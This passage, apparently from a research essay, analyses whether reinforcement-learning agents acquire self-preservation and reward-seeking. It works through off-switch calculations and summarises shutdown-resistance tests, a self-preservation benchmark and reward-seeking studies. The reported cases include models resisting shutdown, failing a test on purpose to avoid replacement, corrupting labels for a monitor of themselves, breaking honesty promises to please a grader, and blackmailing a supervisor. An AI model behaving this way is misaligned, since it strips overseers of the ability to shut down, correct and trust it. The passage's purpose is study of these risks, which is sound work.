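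Several of the experiments support this argument. Q-learning settled on an average of −2.6 in the supervisor task although 2.7 was possible, and Hopper behaved well with a reward that penalized good behaviour. In both cases, a prediction based only on the reward would have been wrong.

However, a policy can learn the behavior that the reward favors without desiring reward. A2C, which learns by a more elaborate version of the formula above, learned to press the button that disabled its off switch. It had tried the button many times in training, and it earned more reward in the runs where it pressed it. Turner's argument is therefore strongest for options that an agent never encountered in training and weakest for those it tried often.

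The argument also applies less to other kinds of system. A planner like the one LeCun proposes scores each plan against its written objective and picks the best one, so that objective directly controls what it does. An evolution strategy doesn't need a policy that pursues reward either, but it keeps whichever policies get the most. Turner's wording allows for such exceptions, since he says only that reward works like a learning rate in many cases.

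### An experiment nobody has reported

None of these experiments measures how an agent's resource acquisition changes when only the criterion changes from reaching a goal to maximizing discounted or average reward. Leike and colleagues kept the reward and discount factor the same and compared learning algorithms. Gladstone varied the discount factor but calculated the value of positions. The grid experiment in MONA varied how far ahead an agent optimized but measured whether it blocked a camera.

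The coffee robot would make a cheap test. Suppose a second machine takes 20 steps to acquire and, in a separate trial, the chance of a switch-off is 1% per step. The earlier calculations give these predictions for an agent that finds the best policy:

| Objective | Second machine | Off switch |
|---|---|---|
| One delivery in the fewest steps, no penalty for being switched off | doesn't acquire it | leaves it alone |
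| Endless deliveries, discounted, γ = 0.9 | doesn't acquire it | leaves it alone |
| Endless deliveries, discounted, γ = 0.99 | acquires it | disables it |
| Endless deliveries, average reward | acquires it | disables it |

Researchers would need to test several learning rules for each row, because a difference in behavior could come from either the criterion or the update. An average-reward learner has to estimate the gain and subtract it from each reward, so its updates differ from those of a discounted learner. The first row also changes the task, because its runs end after one cup.

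## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

Many AI agents in use today are language models connected to tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Developers usually train the model first to predict text (pretraining) and then to imitate example responses (supervised fine-tuning). They then use reinforcement learning to make it better at completing tasks. Researchers have calculated the best policies for agents on small grids, but nobody can do this for a language-model agent. Its training objective is usually simple, though, like an order for a single cup of coffee.

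### One task and one score

In a typical training run, the model receives a task, such as a maths problem or a faulty program, and works until it submits an answer or reaches a length limit. An automated grader scores the result, often with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Developers commonly treat the whole response as a single action, a setting that *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a contextual bandit. The agent sees a situation, acts once and receives its reward, so there is no later reward to discount. When a task takes many steps, developers usually still give the score at the end, with the discount factor γ at or close to 1. Some also subtract a small penalty for length or time.

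If extra steps carry no penalty, the best policy is the one most likely to succeed before the step limit. Like the coffee robot with one delivery to make by a deadline, the agent gains by using spare steps to prevent even an unlikely interruption. Once the grader has scored the answer, nothing the agent does can raise the score. The formal analysis therefore predicts that the agent has a reason to avoid interruption until the task is finished, but not afterwards.

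Only a large penalty for length removes the reason to avoid interruption. Suppose the coffee robot receives a reward of 1 for its only cup, has no deadline, and loses c for each step it runs. If the chance p of being switched off at each step is 0.01, leaving the switch alone is worth (0.1 − c)/0.11 and disabling it is worth 1 − 11c. The robot leaves the switch alone only if c is above about 0.048. At that level, the penalties for an average delivery add up to nearly half the reward. If c is above 0.1, working is no longer worthwhile. With a penalty of 0.001 per step, the robot would still disable the switch unless p was below about 1 in 9,900.

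The score given to an interrupted attempt also affects whether a model learns to avoid or provoke interruptions. GRPO, a common training method, collects several attempts at the same task and makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and half the attempts succeed, so the average is about 0.5. If an interrupted attempt scores 0, training discourages whatever led to the interruption. If it scores 1, the model could learn to provoke interruptions. A score of 0.5 has neither effect. Many training tasks probably include no interruptions, in which case the model's response to one depends on how it generalizes from other experience.

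### Palisade's shutdown test

Palisade Research ran the best-known test of whether language models let people shut them down. As Thorstad describes it, thirteen models had to solve maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, they were told that running the command again would shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

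An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task. This fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to submit all its answers at the end, so a shutdown partway through would keep it from finishing the task. The researchers used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance.

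| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | When the shutdown came | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | during the task | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | during the task | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task | during the task | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | during the task | 100% |
| Original instructions | after the model submitted its answers | 100% |

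Each row covers about 1,000 runs. In the last three conditions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in about 500 runs each.

The last row supports LeCun's point that a robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. With no resistance in 1,000 runs, the true rate in that setting is probably below about 0.3%. However, finishing the task also removes the conflict between two instructions, so a model that simply followed the clearest current request would behave the same way.

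### Task completion or self-preservation

Google DeepMind's researchers concluded that conflicting instructions caused the resistance in this test, and that the resistance is little evidence of a survival drive. In every run where Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or keeping its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. Palisade's researchers largely agree about the cause, and titled their paper *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*.

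In the comments on DeepMind's post, one reader argued that resisting shutdown to finish a task is the instrumental reasoning that safety researchers had predicted, and that a clear instruction merely outweighs it. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that they thought a narrow form of self-preservation was enough to explain the results, in which a model resists because shutdown would stop its current task. The researcher distinguished this from a general form, in which reinforcement learning has made the model protect itself whenever it has the choice.

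Russell's coffee robot has only the narrow form of self-preservation, since it protects itself in order to deliver the coffee. Before the delivery, "task completion" and "self-preservation" are therefore compatible explanations of its behavior. We could tell them apart only after the delivery, when a robot with a general drive to survive would still resist shutdown.

Thorstad adds that Palisade's test used a single task with no serious harm at stake, and that most of the resistance to clear instructions came from one model out of thirteen. These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from the test. But it shows that some capable models will get around a shutdown to finish a list of maths problems, even though nobody told them to protect themselves.

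Gemini often responded to an unexpected shutdown by trying to submit its answers early or save them. This suggests that letting agents save their work would be an easy precaution. An agent that can save its work has less to lose by stopping, just as the laundry robot had less reason to secure itself when it kept credit for the clothes it had already folded.

### SurvAIval

The benchmark *SURVIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) covers many more situations. It defines self-preservation as anything an agent does to block, postpone or undo its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever its reason. In each of 142 scenarios, a simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, give up access to something or report its own mistake. The agent acts through simulated tools. A language model judges its behaviour, and fixed rules check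 whether the outcome the person needed happened.

Across 15 models and 6,944 runs, agents showed self-preservation 26.4% of the time, and in 70% of those cases the needed outcome never happened. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Haiku 5.5's rate was 61%, but in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the person. The study counted this as delay because the person had already delegated the decision, but acknowledged that deferring can be reasonable.

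The researchers changed one condition at a time in 12 of the scenarios. The largest effect came when the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, which reduced the share of runs in which self-preservation blocked the outcome from 24% to 12%. This result is hard to interpret on its own. An objective that ends with the task gives no weight to deletion afterwards, so the drop could mean that the agent's objective extends beyond the task. But a restricted agent may also be better able than a deleted one to finish its present work, which would matter even if the objective ended with the task.

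Four pairs of scenarios are more informative because the scenarios in each pair differ only in the consequences of the agent's decision. The percentages show how often the agent mislabelled examples, failed on purpose or otherwise worked against the request.

| Request | Version | Rate | Comparison | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label examples to train a detector of deception | it will monitor the agent | 21% | it will monitor another agent or a human employee | 7% |
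| Take a short knowledge test | a high score leads to replacement and deletion | 24% | the score has no such consequence | 5% |
| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | the memory holds a clinic's only copy of some notes | 54% | it holds no such notes | 10% |
| Make a cost cut | the cut removes the agent | 51% | the cut removes an ordinary tool | 64% |

Deliberate failure on the knowledge test is the hardest result to reconcile with an objective that covers only the current task, because it makes the agent worse at that task and any benefit comes later. The clinic and cost-cut scenarios, however, suggest that much of what the benchmark counts as self-preservation protects something other than the agent.

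The agents also gave mixed reasons for resisting, citing their own fate in 37% of self-preservation cases, the task in 30% and other people in 19%. Lowering the stakes reduced the cases about the agent's fate from 10% to 3% of all runs, while those about the task stayed at 12%. Making the work less likely to fail without the agent roughly halved the cases about the task and left the others unchanged. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, but resistance over the agent's fate and resistance over the task probably have different causes, because they respond to different changes.

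Agents resisted most often when asked to give up access or computing power, doing so in 69% of runs. Their rate of resistance to shutdown requests ranked near the middle. The 69% figure is evidence about keeping resources, not acquiring them. An agent with an unfinished task has an obvious use for the access it already has, whereas the coffee robot had to stop working to get a second machine.

Who has to act also matters. In the 12 controlled scenarios, the agent had to carry out the step itself, and it blocked the step in 82% of self-preservation cases. In another version, the step would go ahead unless the agent interfered. Self-preservation was slightly more common in that version, at 35% of runs compared with 30%, but the agent blocked the step in fewer than half of those cases. An agent that has to switch itself off can stay on by doing nothing, which is even easier than the single step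 the coffee robot needs to disable its switch.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Comparing versions of one model from different points in its training helps isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) compared versions of o3 from a run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. It tested whether the model acted on what its developers wanted or on what it believed its grader would reward.

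The researchers trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and company leaders preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and company leaders preferred finishing the task. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it could either keep an explicit promise to be honest or break that promise to finish the task.

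| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed its developers' wishes would show the opposite pattern, because the leaders preferred honesty whenever the grader preferred finishing. In 14 other coding tests, the model was also influenced more, on average, by the grader's supposed preferences about programming style as training went on. Training an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests similarly raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

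The effect may not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not reproduce the effect. Olmo 3 differs from the model that showed the effect in too many ways to say why.

None of these experiments included a shutdown. But if a model tries to get a high score from its grader, the relevant off-value is the score it expects for stopping. It would comply if it expected full marks for doing so, and resist if it expected stopping to count as failing the task. This could explain why a one-sentence instruction changed Palisade's results so much, although an ordinary tendency to follow instructions would also explain it.

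### Why varied training can favour reward-seeking

A grader scores only what it can see, so training can strengthen any trait that tends to accompany high scores. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, and found that its estimates closely matched how traits changed in language models during GRPO training. For a trait that a response either has or lacks, a simple version for small updates is

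change in f ≈ learning rate × f(1 − f) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

where f is the share of responses with the trait. The trait spreads if responses that have it score higher, whether or not it caused the higher scores.

A model that looks for a way around an error message will probably solve more problems than one that stops. This persistence might spread, so that the model later treats a shutdown notice as another error message. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proves a related result, that selection in a sandbox favours a policy that always takes the action that advances the task, whatever objectives the agent started with.

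Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring these training pressures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* finds the same tendency in a toy model, where enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if it is very rare at first.

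For example, suppose a trick that works in only one environment raises the score there by 0.5, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards raises the score in every environment by 0.1. If both start equally common and all training takes place in that one environment, the trick has five times the advantage. If developers spread the same amount of training evenly over 100 environments, the trick raises the average score by only 0.005, while the general habit still raises it by 0.1. The general habit has the larger advantage once there are more than five environments.

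More varied training may not remove reward-seeking, though it is the standard remedy for an agent that has learned the wrong goal, such as the CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts its grader can score as well as one that does what its developers intended, so adding environments may not distinguish between them.

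### Goals that outlast an episode

A reward-seeking agent can still have an objective that ends, which limits its incentive to preserve itself or acquire resources. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward in the current episode, so it has nothing left to protect once the grader has scored that episode. But Redwood Research argues that some related motives are at least roughly as plausible and carry different risks.

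Suppose two coffee robots go through the same training, in which every run ends after one cup. One learns the goal of delivering the current cup, while the other learns the goal of delivering as many cups as possible over 1,000 errands. A robot switched off during any errand stays off permanently. After the first delivery, the second robot still has 999 cups left to deliver, so its reason to stay on continues between errands, even though every training run ended after one cup.

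A penalty for running time also becomes much less useful, because the designer has almost no room for error in setting it. A penalty of 0.048 per step was enough to stop the one-cup robot from disabling its switch. For the robot with 1,000 errands, the penalty has to be above about 0.09999, but at 0.1 the robot has no reason to work.

Training scores might not show which goal a robot had learned. If no training run let a robot affect later runs, both robots would do best by delivering each cup, so they would earn the same scores. Højmark and colleagues' measure similarly groups models that value the grader's approval for its own sake with models that seek approval to avoid modification or gain influence later.

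Some agents in SurvAIval failed a knowledge test on purpose to avoid being replaced. A longer-term goal like this could explain their behavior, but so could imitation of the many stories about machines that fear replacement, which a language model would have been trained on.

### Several causes at once

Behaviour that looks like a product of reinforcement learning can appear without it. In one widely discussed test, a model reads fictional company emails and learns that a supervisor plans to shut it down and has a secret. Some models blackmail the supervisor. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied this behaviour in a version of Gemini post-trained only with supervised fine-tuning. They traced it largely to the "teacher", the model that wrote the example responses. Having a different teacher answer some small sets of prompts removed the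 blackmail, but deleting those prompts did not.

A difference between two finished models is weak evidence about the effects of their reinforcement learning. The models in Palisade's test and in SurvAIval came from several developers and differed in their pretraining text, example responses, rewards and safety training all at once. Small changes in a prompt can also have larger effects than the choice of model. For example, one instruction reduced o3's rate of shutdown resistance to 2%.

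Models may also behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it stated that the situation was an evaluation. In their own benchmark, telling agents that they were in an evaluation reduced the rate of self-preservation only from 68% to 60%.

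Højmark and colleagues avoid many of these problems by following one model through a single training run. But they vary the amount of reinforcement learning, not the form of the objective. None of these studies trains copies of one model on the same tasks, changing only the score for an interrupted attempt or the penalty for time, and then tries to shut each copy down. Developers could run that experiment on a small model, since they control both numbers.
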